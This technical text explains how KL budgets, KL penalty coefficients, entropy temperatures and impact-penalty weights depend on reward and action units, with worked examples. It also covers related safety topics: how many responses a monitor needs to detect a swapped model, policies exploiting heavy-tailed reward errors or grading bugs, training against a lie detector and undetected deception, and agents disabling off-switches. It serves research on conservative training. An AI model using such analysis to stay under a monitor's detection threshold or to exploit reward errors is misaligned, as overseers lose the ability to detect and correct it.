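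The direction of the divergence matters too. The reverse divergence, KL(γ‖π), averages over the base policy instead of the new one. For the quantilizer with q = 1/2, the usual divergence is 0.693 nats and the reverse is infinite, because the quantilizer never picks A or B. The gap is also large for best-of-n sampling. Mroueh shows that the divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n in the usual direction and at most n − 1 − log n in reverse. For n = 100, these bounds are about 3.6 and 94 nats.

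On puzzles, SPO's planning step may move up to 0.5 nats from the current policy, measured by KL in the usual direction. The training step that follows is limited to 0.001 nats of KL in the other direction. These limits apply to different quantities, so we can't use their ratio of 500 to judge how much stricter the training step is.

The size of a language model's KL budget also depends on whether the divergence is measured per token or per response. A token is a word or a piece of one, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The divergence per response is therefore the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over responses sampled from the new policy. At 0.01 nats per token, the divergence for a 500-token response is 5 nats.

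A model can also meet a limit on average KL per token by padding its response. If it adds 500 tokens on which it agrees exactly with the base, its average falls to 0.005 nats, but the response still diverges by 5 nats in total. A limit on the total prevents this, but gives long answers less room to change at each token.

Harris, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability*, relate nats to how many responses a monitor must read, one at a time, to detect that someone has replaced the base model. If the monitor accepts a false-alarm probability of α, detection takes at least log(1/α)/KL responses on average, where KL is the divergence per complete response. Good tests come close to this bound when α is small. With α = 1%, the minimum average is about 460 responses for a divergence of 0.01 nats and about 10.5 for 0.439 nats. This interpretation covers only how easy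 a change is to notice, and a change that is hard to notice can still do harm.

### How much reward a budget can buy

For many rewards, the size of the budget also limits how much expected score the agent can gain. The function g gives the bound. For any β above zero, g(β) is at least as high as the expected score of every policy within the budget. Writing μ for the mean score under the base distribution and E for an average under it,

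gain ≤ β·ε + β·log E[exp((r − μ)/β)]

The last term depends on the tails of the scores. A reward is sub-Gaussian with scale σ if log E[exp(t·(r − μ))] ≤ t²σ²/2 for every number t, which means roughly that extreme scores are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Setting t = 1/β turns the bound into β·ε + σ²/(2β). This is smallest at β = σ/√(2ε), which gives

gain ≤ σ·√(2ε)

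A normally distributed reward reaches this limit exactly. A budget of half a nat then allows a gain of one standard deviation, 2 nats allow two, and 8 nats allow four, so each further standard deviation requires a larger increase in the budget than the last.

In the four-action example, the bound holds with σ equal to the standard deviation of the scores, about 1.12. At 0.439 nats, it limits the gain to 1.05, and the agent's actual gain is 0.99.

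The standard deviation can be too small a value for σ. The squared scores have a standard deviation of 3.5, which gives a limit of 3.28, but the agent gains 3.40. Squaring has made the scores lopsided, so the bound needs a larger σ. Half the range of the scores always works as σ, and here it gives a limit of about 4.2.

The gain has the same unit as σ, so equal budgets can allow different gains on two tasks. If scores are normally distributed with σ = 1 on one task and σ = 20 on another, a KL budget of half a nat allows a gain of one point on the first and 20 points on the second, which is one standard deviation in both cases.

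Mroueh derives the bound for language models and notes that no training algorithm can beat it, because it depends only on how the reward is distributed under the base. The bound also fits earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues (2022), who trained models against an imperfect reward model. Mroueh reports that the reward rose roughly with the square root of the divergence, both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-n sampling. But a second reward, standing in for human preferences, eventually fell as the policy moved further from the base. The bound limits how far the agent can raise its score, but a higher score may not be what the designer wanted.

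### Heavy tails remove the limit

Some rewards have no finite σ. If the tail is heavy enough that E[exp(t·r)] is infinite for every t above zero, the gain is unbounded, however small the KL budget.

Suppose that with small probability p the agent samples from the top fraction g of the base distribution, ranked by score, and otherwise behaves exactly like the base. Its divergence is at most p·log(1/g), so it stays within a budget of ε if p = ε/log(1/g). Because of the logarithm, p shrinks only slowly as g gets smaller. If the scores have a heavy tail, those in the top fraction can grow much faster than p shrinks.

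For example, suppose the chance that a score exceeds x is 1/x² for every x above 1, so the mean score is 2. With a budget of only 0.1 nats, the agent can aim for the top millionth of the distribution about 0.7% of the time, which raises its expected score by about 14. If it instead aims for the top trillionth about 0.4% of the time, the gain is about 7,200. The gain grows without limit as the agent aims for smaller fractions on the same budget, even though it behaves like the base more than 99% of the time.

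Heavy tails are also a feature of a distribution's shape. Taking the logarithm of these scores preserves their order but makes the tail light enough that every KL budget gives a finite gain. The change doesn't affect a quantilizer's policy. Even on the original scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 gains only about 4.3, because it can't concentrate its probability on a tiny part of the top tenth.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what this means when the reward is the true utility plus an error. It shows that if the error has a heavy tail, some policies get arbitrarily high reward but no more utility than the base model, despite a KL penalty. The policy in the example suggests how this can happen. If the extreme scores are mistakes, the policy collects them in under 1% of its responses and otherwise behaves like the base model. If the error has a light tail,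 however, the best policies reach arbitrarily high utility as the penalty is relaxed.

Kwa and colleagues also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They warn that future sources of reward may differ, since heavy tails are common in real-world data. With a finite set of actions, the gain can never exceed the highest score minus the mean, but one grading bug that awards a million points can make this bound too high to be useful.

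### Holding training to a target

Designers often enforce a KL budget by adjusting the penalty coefficient β during training until the policy's actual KL divergence reaches a target. Harris and colleagues cite Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2017, in connection with this approach. Soft actor-critic, another reinforcement-learning algorithm, can hold the policy's randomness at a target in a similar way.

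Macfarlane and colleagues chose a budget for SPO so that its setting would not depend on the scale of the reward. They argue that a penalty coefficient may need a lot of retuning in each new environment, and report that they found a budget, ε, that "generalised across all environments explored". The settings they list are slightly less uniform, with ε = 0.2 for three simulated robots and ε = 0.5 for two kinds of puzzle. For V-MPO, a related algorithm they used for comparison, they set the corresponding budget to 0.05 on the robots and 0.5 on the puzzles.

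This is consistent with the invariance proof, because robot tasks and puzzles differ in much more than the unit of reward. Larger budgets led to better performance on one of the robot tasks, so the choice of ε still matters.

SPO's adaptive β was among the best settings in all the environments. A fixed β could also do well, but only after a search over a wide range of values. The main advantage of a budget in these experiments is therefore that it is easier to tune. By contrast, another baseline used a fixed temperature, and its reward was multiplied by 10 on the Rubik's Cube but left unchanged on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

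Hollinsworth and colleagues needed a KL target to test whether larger language models end up more or less deceptive when trained using a lie detector to decide which responses a more careful labeller should check. Their models ranged from 0.6 billion to 405 billion parameters. An earlier study of the method had used a fixed penalty coefficient, but the same coefficient gives different KL divergences at different model sizes, so a difference in deception could simply reflect how far each model had moved from its base.

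They therefore set a target of 0.15 and used a feedback controller to adjust β. The controller adds up three terms:

- 5 times the amount by which the divergence currently exceeds the target
- 0.01 times the excess accumulated so far
- 50 times a smoothed measure of how fast the divergence is rising

It also never lets β fall below 0.05. The realised KL stayed close to the target. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the median β ranged from 0.09 to 0.20, depending on how many lies the detector was set to catch. In one run β went from 0.05 to 7.76, so no fixed coefficient would have kept the KL near the target throughout that run.

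The target of 0.15 doesn't depend on the unit of reward, but the controller's three multipliers and its minimum of 0.05 do, because the controller outputs β in reward per nat. If someone divided the reward by 100 and kept the same settings, the right values of β would fall to around 0.001 or 0.002, and the minimum of 0.05 would hold the model well short of its target. Dividing the multipliers and the minimum by 100 as well would fix the problem, as would having the controller adjust β by percentages, with no fixed minimum.

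Anyone who borrows the target also needs to know whether it is a total per response or an average per token. A total of 0.15 nats per response allows a gain of at most 0.55σ for a sub-Gaussian reward. An average of 0.15 nats per token would come to 37.5 nats over a 250-token response, which would raise the limit to 8.7σ.

Hollinsworth and colleagues then checked whether the controller had affected their conclusions by repeating the main experiment on Llama models with a fixed β. The realised KL now varied with model size, and it was larger when the detector missed more lies, because undetected lies earned more reward per nat. Fixing the divergence had made the comparison between model sizes cleaner, but the rates of undetected deception were very close either way. Fixing it might matter more where the divergence has a stronger effect on the behaviour of interest.

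A controller can keep the divergence at a target, but someone still has to choose the target. Harris and colleagues propose having the agent maximise its expected reward divided by its divergence, so that the problem itself determines how far the agent diverges. In their setting, the resulting policy collects the most reward before the monitor catches the agent. The rule has no parameter to set, and multiplying the reward by ten doesn't change the policy.

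However, the rule does depend on the zero point of the reward, which must be high enough that the base policy's average reward is negative. If the four scores are −2, −1, 0 and 1, the agent diverges by 0.37 nats. If the designer subtracts another half point from every score, the divergence rises to 1.11 nats. With a fixed budget, the same subtraction would not change the agent's divergence.

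## KL penalty coefficients are measured in reward per nat

Under a KL penalty, the designer directly sets the coefficient β, in units of reward per nat of divergence. A penalty of one dollar per nat is the same as 100 cents per nat. If the designer converts the reward from dollars to cents but leaves β at 1, the penalty falls to one cent per nat, a hundredth of what it was.

### Multiplying the reward has the same effect as dividing β

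Suppose the designer multiplies every score by a positive number c. The agent's objective becomes

c·R(π) − β·KL(π‖γ) = c·( R(π) − (β/c)·KL(π‖γ) )

The factor c outside the brackets doesn't affect which policy is best. The agent therefore chooses as if the scores had stayed the same and the coefficient had fallen to β/c. This argument works for any set of policies, including the ones that a particular neural network can represent. The exponential formula leads to the same conclusion, because the policy γ·exp(r/β) contains the scores and the coefficient only as the ratio r/β. (Some papers, such as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), write exp(βr) instead, and there a tenfold reward calls for a tenth of the β.)

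In the four-action example, β = 1 gives a divergence of 0.439 nats. If we multiply the scores by 10 and leave β at 1, the agent picks D 99.995% of the time and the divergence rises to 1.386 nats, just under the maximum of log 4. Raising β to 10 restores the original policy.

As under a KL budget, adding a constant to the reward makes no difference, even if the constant varies from prompt to prompt, but rescaling the reward does. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that two reward models can rank every pair of responses the same way and still lead to different policies.

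Training a reward model with the usual Bradley–Terry model of preferences gives its scores a unit. The gap between two scores is the log odds that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring response. If 73% of labellers prefer the better response, the gap is about 1, and if 95% do, it is about 2.9. A company that switches to more consistent labellers may therefore get a reward model with larger gaps. The same β would then let the trained policy move further from the base policy, even though the responses are no better or worse.

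### Why σ/β governs how far the policy moves

How much divergence does a given β produce? Write μ for the mean score under the base distribution, σ for the standard deviation, and t for 1/β. Define

K(t) = log Σ γ(a)·exp( t·(r(a) − μ) )

The first derivative K′(t) is the gain in expected score over the base, and the second derivative K″(t) is the variance of the scores under the new policy. Putting the exponential policy into the definition of KL divergence gives KL = t·K′(t) − K(t). When we differentiate this with respect to t, the K′ terms cancel, leaving dKL/dt = t·K″(t).

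At t = 0 the policy equals the base, so the divergence is zero and the variance is σ². If the variance stays close to σ² as t rises to 1/β, adding up the growth gives

KL ≈ σ²/(2β²)

and the gain in expected score is about σ²/β. The same expansion covers any other feature of the agent's behaviour, such as the length of its responses. The average of the feature changes by about its covariance with the score, divided by β.

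The approximation depends on the reward only through σ/β, which is a pure number because changing the reward's unit multiplies σ and the equivalent β by the same factor. The agent raises its expected score by about σ²/β, which is σ/β standard deviations. The gain is therefore about one standard deviation when β equals σ, and about two when β is half of σ.

The coefficient alone gives only half of this information. With β = 0.1, the divergence is about 0.5 nats on a task where σ = 0.1. On a task where σ = 10, the same formula gives 5,000 nats, so in practice the penalty hardly restrains the agent.

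For a language model, the relevant σ is the spread of scores among responses to the same prompt. The average divergence is roughly the average of these within-prompt variances, divided by 2β². Differences in average score between prompts don't matter, because they shift all the scores for a prompt by the same amount.

Editing a reward can change how cautious the agent is, even at the same β. Lamparth and colleagues study methods that remove a bias by subtracting the part of the reward that a feature such as length predicts, and they warn that this also changes the reward's scale. If length accounts for half of the reward's within-prompt variance, removing it roughly halves the divergence from the base policy at the same β. Models trained on the original and edited rewards therefore differ in their distance from the base as well as in the bias, which affects any comparison a designer makes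 between them.

### Where the approximation fails

The table compares the approximation with the exact divergence for the four actions, whose scores have a standard deviation of 1.12.

| β | σ/β | Approximate KL (nats) | Exact KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.00625 | 0.00622 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.156 | 0.141 |
| 1 | 1.12 | 0.625 | 0.439 |
| 0.5 | 2.24 | 2.50 | 0.931 |
| 0.1 | 11.2 | 62.5 | 1.386 |

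The approximation is very good when σ/β is small, but at β = 1 it is more than 40% too high. The agent then picks D so often that the variance of its scores has fallen from 1.25 to 0.62, so the divergence grows more slowly than the formula predicts. When β is small enough, the formula gives a value above log 4, the largest divergence any policy on these actions can have.

The approximation can also be too low. With the squared scores 0, 1, 4 and 9 and β = 10, it gives 0.061 nats, while the exact value is 0.067, because moving probability towards the isolated high score at first raises the variance. For normally distributed scores, the variance doesn't change, so the approximation is exact for every β.

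Rare, very high scores are the most dangerous case. Suppose a grading bug gives 100 points to one response in a million and every other response gets 0. The standard deviation is 0.1. With β = 5, σ/β is 0.02 and the approximate divergence is 0.0002 nats, so the policy would be almost identical to the base. But the formula for the optimal policy multiplies the weight of the buggy response by exp(20), or about 485 million. The agent produces it 99.8% of the time, and the actual divergence is 13.8 nats. The approximation is safe only if (r − μ)/β is small for every response, even those that are very unlikely under the base.

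With infinitely many possible responses, the optimal policy may not exist. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* notes that it exists only if the average of exp(r/β) under the base is finite, which is always true when the reward has an upper limit. If the rewards under the base are exponentially distributed with mean 1, the average is finite only when β is above 1. Like β, this threshold is in units of reward, so changing the unit without rescaling β can leave the problem with no optimal policy.

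A designer can avoid the approximation by reweighting samples from the base. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* sampled 8,192 responses per prompt, weighted each by its exponentiated score, and used the weights to compute the divergence without training a new model. A sample that size would probably still miss the grading bug, since it has less than a 1% chance of containing a one-in-a-million response.

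### How soft actor-critic stopped tuning the reward scale

Reinforcement-learning researchers encountered the equivalence between rescaling the reward and changing the coefficient in 2018. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) trained simulated robots to maximise reward plus α times the entropy of the policy, a measure of how random it is. With N discrete actions, the policy's KL divergence from a uniform base distribution is log N minus its entropy, so an entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty towards acting uniformly at random, and the temperature α plays the role of β. The bonus was meant to help the robots explore, though, rather than to keep them close to trusted behaviour.

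Haarnoja and colleagues left the temperature α out of most of their formulas because multiplying the reward by 1/α has the same effect. They tuned the reward multiplier instead, and found that it was the only hyperparameter that needed tuning. On a task with a simulated four-legged robot, a small multiplier made the policy nearly uniform, so it failed to exploit the reward. With a large multiplier, the policy improved quickly at first but then became nearly deterministic, and the robot settled on a poor way of moving.

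The tuned multiplier was 5 for four of the six tasks, and 10 and 20 for two versions of a humanoid robot. In the original units of reward, these correspond to temperatures of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The range is only a factor of four, but five of the six tasks came from the same benchmark suite, so less similar tasks could easily need a wider one. By contrast, a smoothing parameter in the same algorithm worked at 0.005 on every task.

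The follow-up paper, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), replaced the fixed temperature α with a target for the average entropy. The algorithm raises α when the policy is less random than the target and lowers it when the policy is more random, much as a controller can hold a KL target. This lets the temperature adapt to the size of the reward, which varies between tasks and also during training, because a better policy collects more reward. A fixed temperature that suits an untrained robot may therefore be wrong for the same robot later.

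The target entropy was minus the number of action dimensions, which is −6 for a robot with six joints to control. With this rule, the algorithm did well on all the benchmark tasks without a separate temperature search for each. The method also trained a real four-legged robot to walk in about two hours. Searching over temperatures would be much harder on a physical robot, which can break when it falls.

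Wang and Ni (2020), in *Meta-SAC*, replied that the target entropy is also a hyperparameter that needs tuning for each task. They accepted that the rule for setting it works well on the standard simulated robots, but pointed out that nobody had explained where the rule came from or whether it would work elsewhere. Their method adjusts α during training to raise the estimated return of the updated policy. It performed about as well as the entropy target on three easier tasks and more than 10% better on the humanoid. On the easier tasks, the original algorithm with a temperature chosen by search did slightly better than either.

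This is reasonable evidence that one entropy target isn't best for every task, although it comes from five runs per method on four tasks. It doesn't show how to set a conservatism parameter. In Wang and Ni's method, α fell almost to zero late in training because a robot that has learned its task gains little from more exploration. A rule that chooses β to maximise reward would tend to remove the restraint in the same way, even though the restraint is needed if the reward contains a mistake.

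### Entropy targets depend on the units of the actions

An entropy target has no reward units, but for continuous actions it depends on the units of the actions. A continuous policy assigns each action a probability density instead of a probability, and its differential entropy is the average negative log density. A uniform distribution over an interval of width w has differential entropy log w, which is negative when w is below 1.

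If a motor command runs from −1 to 1 and the entropy target is −1, a uniform policy meets the target when its width is 1/e, or about 0.37, which is 18% of the range. If the same command is expressed in hundredths, it runs from −100 to 100. A target of −1 still corresponds to a width of 0.37, which is now only 0.18% of the range. To keep the same behaviour, the designer has to add log 100, or about 4.6, to the target for each action dimension.

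Haarnoja and colleagues confined every action to the range from −1 to 1 and corrected the densities accordingly. Their target therefore requires about the same relative precision on each joint of each robot, which may partly explain why one formula worked for all of them. The same formula will produce a different amount of randomness in a system with a different range of actions.

Fixing α instead of the target avoids this problem. Measuring the action in hundredths adds the same constant to the entropy of every policy, so the best policy doesn't change. A nonlinear change, such as describing each command by its cube, adds more entropy to some policies than others and can change the best policy even with α fixed.

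Writing the actions in different coordinates multiplies the densities of the new policy and the base by the same factor at each action, so their ratio, and therefore the KL divergence, stays the same. A KL budget depends on neither the unit of reward nor the units of the actions, while a KL coefficient depends only on the unit of reward.

### Training speed breaks the exchange before convergence

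Multiplying the reward by c has exactly the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing β by c, but training approaches that policy gradually and may stop early. The scaled objective is c times the objective with β/c, so its gradient is also c times as large. In plain gradient ascent, a run with rewards multiplied by c is therefore identical to a run with β divided by c and a learning rate c times as high. If the learning rate stays the same, the two runs can reach the same policy, but at different speeds.

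An experiment on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model trains against a reward model, shows this difference in speed. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retrained the reward model to give more credit for headers, bold text and list markers. They then continued training three existing 1.7-billion-parameter policies, using KL coefficients of 0.0025, 0.005 and 0.01. They ran each combination of policy and coefficient once with the edited reward model and once with an unedited control, for a total of 18 runs of 400 steps each.

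A curve fitted to the extra formatting that the edit produced rises quickly at first and then levels off. Its time constant measures how long it takes to level off.

| β | Extra formatting elements per response at the end | Time constant (steps) | Initial rise per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 7.4 | 42 | 0.150 |
| 0.005 | 6.0 | 28 | 0.122 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 17 | 0.137 |

The initial rise hardly depends on β, because the policy has not yet moved in response to the edit and there is no extra divergence to penalize. It does depend on the scale of the reward, and doubling the reward should roughly double the early response. Wang and colleagues describe the within-prompt spread of rewards as acting like a learning rate under their training algorithm.

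### Trained models respond to β less than the theory predicts

By the end of these runs, raising β had reduced the extra formatting, but by less than the formula for the optimum suggests. If the change in a feature is its covariance with the change in reward divided by β, quadrupling β should cut the extra formatting to a quarter. It fell only by about half, from 7.4 to 3.9 elements. On a log-log plot, the slope is −0.46 for the extra formatting and −0.67 for the time constant, while the theory predicts −1 for both.

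In a larger set of runs in the same study, with β = 0.005, the policies also moved less than the theory predicts. After 200 steps, headers, list markers and length had changed by 41 to 49 times their covariance with the change in reward, compared with a predicted multiple of 1/β, or 200, at the optimum.

Wang and colleagues conjecture that training itself pulls the policy back towards its starting point, perhaps because steps have a finite size or because the algorithm clips large updates. They model this pull by adding an implicit coefficient β₀ to the coefficient β that the designer sets, which gives an effective coefficient of β + β₀. The best fit is β₀ = 0.0065, which makes the three effective coefficients 0.009, 0.0115 and 0.0165. These differ by a factor of only 1.8, compared with 4 for the coefficients the designer set. With this one extra parameter, the model fits the three curves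 almost as well as fitting each curve separately, and much better than a model with β₀ = 0.

An implicit coefficient would break the exchange because a designer who changes the unit of reward can rescale β but can't rescale β₀. Suppose β is 0.005, and the designer doubles both the reward and β, which should change nothing. The policy's response is proportional to the reward divided by β + β₀. Doubling the reward doubles the top of this fraction, but the bottom only rises from 0.0115 to 0.0165, so the policy moves about 39% further than before. Changing β alone would also have less effect than expected, since halving it to 0.0025 would increase the response by only 28%. (If β₀ came from something that grows in proportion to the reward, the exchange would survive.)

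The evidence for β₀ is suggestive but not strong. The analysis was exploratory, and the estimates for the three starting policies ranged from 0.0034 to 0.0186. A single fixed β₀ also can't describe the results of a later test with 27 runs. Wang and colleagues fitted a β₀ of 0.0029 when the edit raised the reward for formatting, but found no sign of one when the edit lowered it. At β = 0.02, the response to the lower reward was about 90% of what the designer's own coefficient predicts.

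A slope shallower than −1 can also arise without an implicit coefficient. The theoretical slope comes from the small-tilt approximation, and the exact optimum can have a different slope. In the four-action example, which has no implicit coefficient, halving β from 1 to 0.5 raises the gain in expected score from 0.99 to 1.34, a log-log slope of −0.44. Wang and colleagues argue that formatting had not hit a ceiling, since it kept rising as β fell. But the gain in the four-action example also keeps rising as β falls, so their evidence rules out only a hard limit, not a gradual one. If a gradual limit explains the slope, the exchange between reward scale and β could still be exact at convergence.

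A more direct test would multiply the reward and β by the same number, correct the learning rate, and check whether the trained policy stays the same. The 18 runs changed only β, so they can't separate the two explanations.

The coefficient in a configuration file is a poor guide to how far a trained model has moved from its starting policy. It may also be unsafe to extrapolate to very small coefficients. When Wang and colleagues lowered β to 0.00125, more than a tenth of the responses hit the length limit in all six runs with edited reward models. They recommend that teams track the KL divergence from the starting policy throughout training, along with the behaviour the edit was meant to change.

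## Impact penalty weights convert one unit into another

An agent with an impact penalty maximises R − λ·D, where R is the reward, D measures the agent's side effects, and the impact penalty weight λ is the amount of reward subtracted per unit of D. A KL penalty has the same form, but the definition of KL divergence fixes its unit, the nat. The designer of an impact penalty has to choose a unit for D as well as for the reward, and the value of λ depends on both.

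Suppose the designer multiplies the reward by c and the impact measure by k. The agent behaves as before if the new weight is λ·c/k, because

c·R − (λ·c/k)·(k·D) = c·(R − λ·D)

For example, a cleaning robot might earn 1 point per room and lose 2 points per kilogram of breakage. If the designer records breakage in grams instead, λ has to fall from 2 to 0.002. If each room earns 10 points and breakage stays in kilograms, λ has to rise to 20.

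### Attainable utility preservation

Breakage is easy to weigh, but a designer can't list every kind of damage in advance. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a more general measure, attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalizes an agent for changing its ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each auxiliary reward i, the Q-value Q_i(s, a) is the discounted total the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and from then on pursued only that reward. The penalty compares each action with ∅, which means doing nothing:

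PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

The penalty counts gains in the agent's ability to pursue goals as well as losses. An agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply to this change.

The Q-values are in the units of the auxiliary rewards, which are arbitrary, so Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by a positive number, SCALE(s), that is in the same units:

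R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ·PENALTY(s, a)/SCALE(s)

"Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation" gives two choices for SCALE, which divides the penalty. If the auxiliary rewards are all positive, SCALE can be their total attainable value, Σ Q_i(s, ∅). The scaled penalty is then a proportion, and λ is the number of points deducted for a 100% change in what the agent could attain. At λ = 0.67, the agent loses 0.067 points for a 10% change. SCALE can also be the penalty of some mild action, which then serves as a unit of impact, and λ is the number of points deducted per unit.

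Part (a) of their Proposition 1 covers the auxiliary rewards. If every auxiliary reward r becomes c·r + b, with c > 0, each Q-value becomes c·Q_i + b/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. The b terms cancel in each difference, so the penalty is multiplied by c. If SCALE is itself the penalty of some action, it is also multiplied by c, and R_AUP stays the same.

Part (b) covers the main reward. If R becomes c·R + b, the designer must multiply λ by c to keep the optimal policy. The AUP reward is then c·R_AUP + b, which ranks policies as before. (This assumes that the agent can't change the length of the episode.)

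Turner and colleagues loosely interpret λ as the designer's belief about how badly the reward might be misspecified. This interpretation needs a fixed unit of reward, because converting the reward from dollars to cents multiplies λ by 100 without changing the designer's belief.

### What SCALE removes and what it leaves

The full invariance in part (a) requires SCALE to be a penalty. If SCALE is the total of the Q-values instead, a common factor c still cancels, but a shift b doesn't, because with n auxiliary rewards it adds n·b/(1 − δ) to SCALE and nothing to the penalty.

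Suppose doing nothing has a Q-value of 10 under each of two auxiliary rewards. Pushing a crate into a corner cuts the first value to 5. Blocking a door cuts the second to 6. Moving a chair, the mild action, cuts both to 9.5. The table gives the penalties for the crate and the door under each choice of SCALE.

| Auxiliary rewards | Crate, SCALE = total | Door, SCALE = total | Crate, SCALE = chair | Door, SCALE = chair |
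|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.25 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 |
| Both multiplied by 100 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 |
| Every Q-value raised by 20 | 0.083 | 0.067 | 5 | 4 |
| Only the second multiplied by 10 | 0.045 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 7.3 |

Adding only 0.08 to the reward at every step raises every Q-value by 20 when the discount factor is 0.996. If SCALE is the total of the Q-values, this shrinks both penalties as much as cutting λ to a third would. Subtracting a constant instead could bring the total to zero, where the penalties are undefined, or below zero, where they become bonuses.

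Multiplying only the second reward by 10 is worse, because it changes which action has the larger penalty, and adjusting λ cannot undo that. Both choices of SCALE have this problem, since both add up the auxiliary rewards before dividing. A designer could avoid it by dividing each change by that reward's own Q-value and then adding up the ratios. The crate would then score 0.5 and the door 0.4, whatever the unit of either reward. The problem hardly arises in the experiments of Turner and colleagues, because they draw all the auxiliary rewards at random from the same range, 0 to 1.

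Using a mild action to set SCALE also has a weakness, because SCALE, and therefore the unit of impact, depends on the state. If the mild action is moving a chair and this blocks the only exit, SCALE is large and every other action looks harmless by comparison. If moving the chair changes nothing, SCALE is zero and the ratio is undefined.

### The threshold at λ = 1

One case in the experiments shows clearly which unit SCALE removes. Four of the five test environments end when the agent reaches a goal square, which earns a reward of 1. After the episode ends, the agent can't collect any auxiliary reward, so every Q-value drops to zero. The penalty for reaching the goal therefore equals the total of the Q-values, which is SCALE, and the agent receives

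1 − λ

for finishing. Doing nothing earns zero and has no penalty. If λ is above 1, the agent never ends the episode by reaching the goal, even though the environments differ and the auxiliary rewards are random. Without SCALE, the threshold would depend on the size of the Q-values and so would differ from one environment to the next.

But this threshold is 1 because the goal reward is 1. SCALE removes the unit of the auxiliary rewards but leaves the unit of the main reward. If reaching the goal earned 10, the agent would receive 10 − λ, and the threshold would be 10. With λ still at 0.67, the final penalty would take less than 7% of the goal reward instead of two thirds. By part (b) of the proposition, λ would have to be 6.7 to preserve the original tradeoff.

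The threshold also depends on the value assigned to finished episodes. Suppose the designer raises every Q-value by 20, as in the table, including the values after an episode ends. Finishing then lowers each value from 30 to 20, for a total loss of 20 out of 60, and the threshold rises to 3. If the values after the end stay at zero, finishing loses all 60 and the threshold stays at 1.

### How λ behaved in the gridworlds

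The environments are small grids, and each tests for one side effect. In one, the shortest route pushes a crate irreversibly into a corner, and in another it runs into a pacing human. A third tests whether the agent disables its off-switch. In the fourth, the agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and might then put the vase back to reduce its impact penalty. The last tests whether the agent interferes with a pallet on its way to a human. The agent scores 1 for completing the task and loses 2 for causing the side effect, but it never observes the loss.

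By default, Turner and colleagues used 30 auxiliary rewards, a discount factor of 0.996 and λ = 0.67. They trained each agent for 6,000 episodes and then varied one setting at a time. In the crate environment, the side effect appeared when λ was small. They suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

This works if, as λ decreases, the safe plan becomes worthwhile before the harmful one does. Suppose the safe route earns a discounted reward of 0.98 and has a total scaled penalty of 1.05, while the harmful route earns 0.99 with a penalty of 1.3. The safe route beats doing nothing when λ is below 0.98/1.05, or about 0.93. The harmful route beats the safe one only when λ is below 0.01/0.25, or 0.04. The agent takes the safe route for any λ between these limits, which would explain how one λ could work in several environments. Multiplying the reward by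 10 multiplies both limits by 10.

Sometimes there is no such range. The simplest version of AUP, which learns without a model of the environment, leaves the off-switch alone only when λ is above 1, and at those values it never reaches a goal. The penalty compares the two actions after a single step, before most of the effect of disabling the switch appears. In a simplified example, Turner and colleagues calculate a penalty of 1, whereas comparing with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − δ), or 250 at their discount factor. A version that plans nine steps ahead passed all five tests at λ = 0.67.

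The discount factor also matters. When it was low, the auxiliary Q-values depended mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings, so ordinary movement incurred a large penalty and the same λ restrained the agent more, even with SCALE in place. The number of auxiliary rewards mattered less, and five were enough to prevent the side effect. Turner (2022) reports in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that AUP also produces conservative behaviour in more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life.

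### Relative reachability has a maximum

Another way to avoid an arbitrary unit is to choose an impact measure that has none. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, ask how many states the agent has made harder to reach. The reachability of one state from another is a number between 0 and 1, and without discounting it is the probability that the agent can ever get there. The deviation is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with a baseline such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. It also lies between 0 and 1, so λ is the price of losing access to everything. (Krakovna and colleagues call this weight β.)

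The weight still has the unit of the main reward. The goal reward in these experiments was 50, and for each penalty in each environment, Krakovna and colleagues searched over eight weights from 0.1 to 300, or 0.002 to 6 times the goal reward. They kept the weight with the best true performance, which the agent can't observe and a designer usually can't measure. The results show that a suitable weight existed for the successful penalties, but not that one weight would have worked everywhere.

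The maximum of 1 also limits how much the penalty can grow. Suppose a room contains 100 vases, which the agent can break but not mend, and there is no discounting. Each vase is intact in half of all possible states, so breaking one gives a deviation of 0.5. Breaking a second adds 0.25, and breaking all 100 brings the total to just under 1. With λ = 10, the first vase adds 5 points to the penalty and the fifth adds only 0.31. Krakovna and colleagues designed the measure to penalize breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one, but in this example the penalty for a hundred is less than twice the penalty for one.

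The deviation also depends on how the designer describes the world. If there is one vase, breaking it gives a deviation of 0.5. If the state also records which of ten directions an intact vase is facing, and the agent can turn it, breaking it removes ten of every eleven states and the deviation is 0.91. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. That would help with both problems, but someone would have to choose or learn the weights.

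The choice of baseline determines how often the agent is penalized for the same impact. If the baseline is never having acted, the penalty applies on every step for as long as the difference lasts, so the unit of λ is reward per unit of impact per step. A stepwise baseline penalizes each action only once. Breaking a vase with 15 steps left therefore incurs a total penalty 15 times as large under the first baseline as under the stepwise one.

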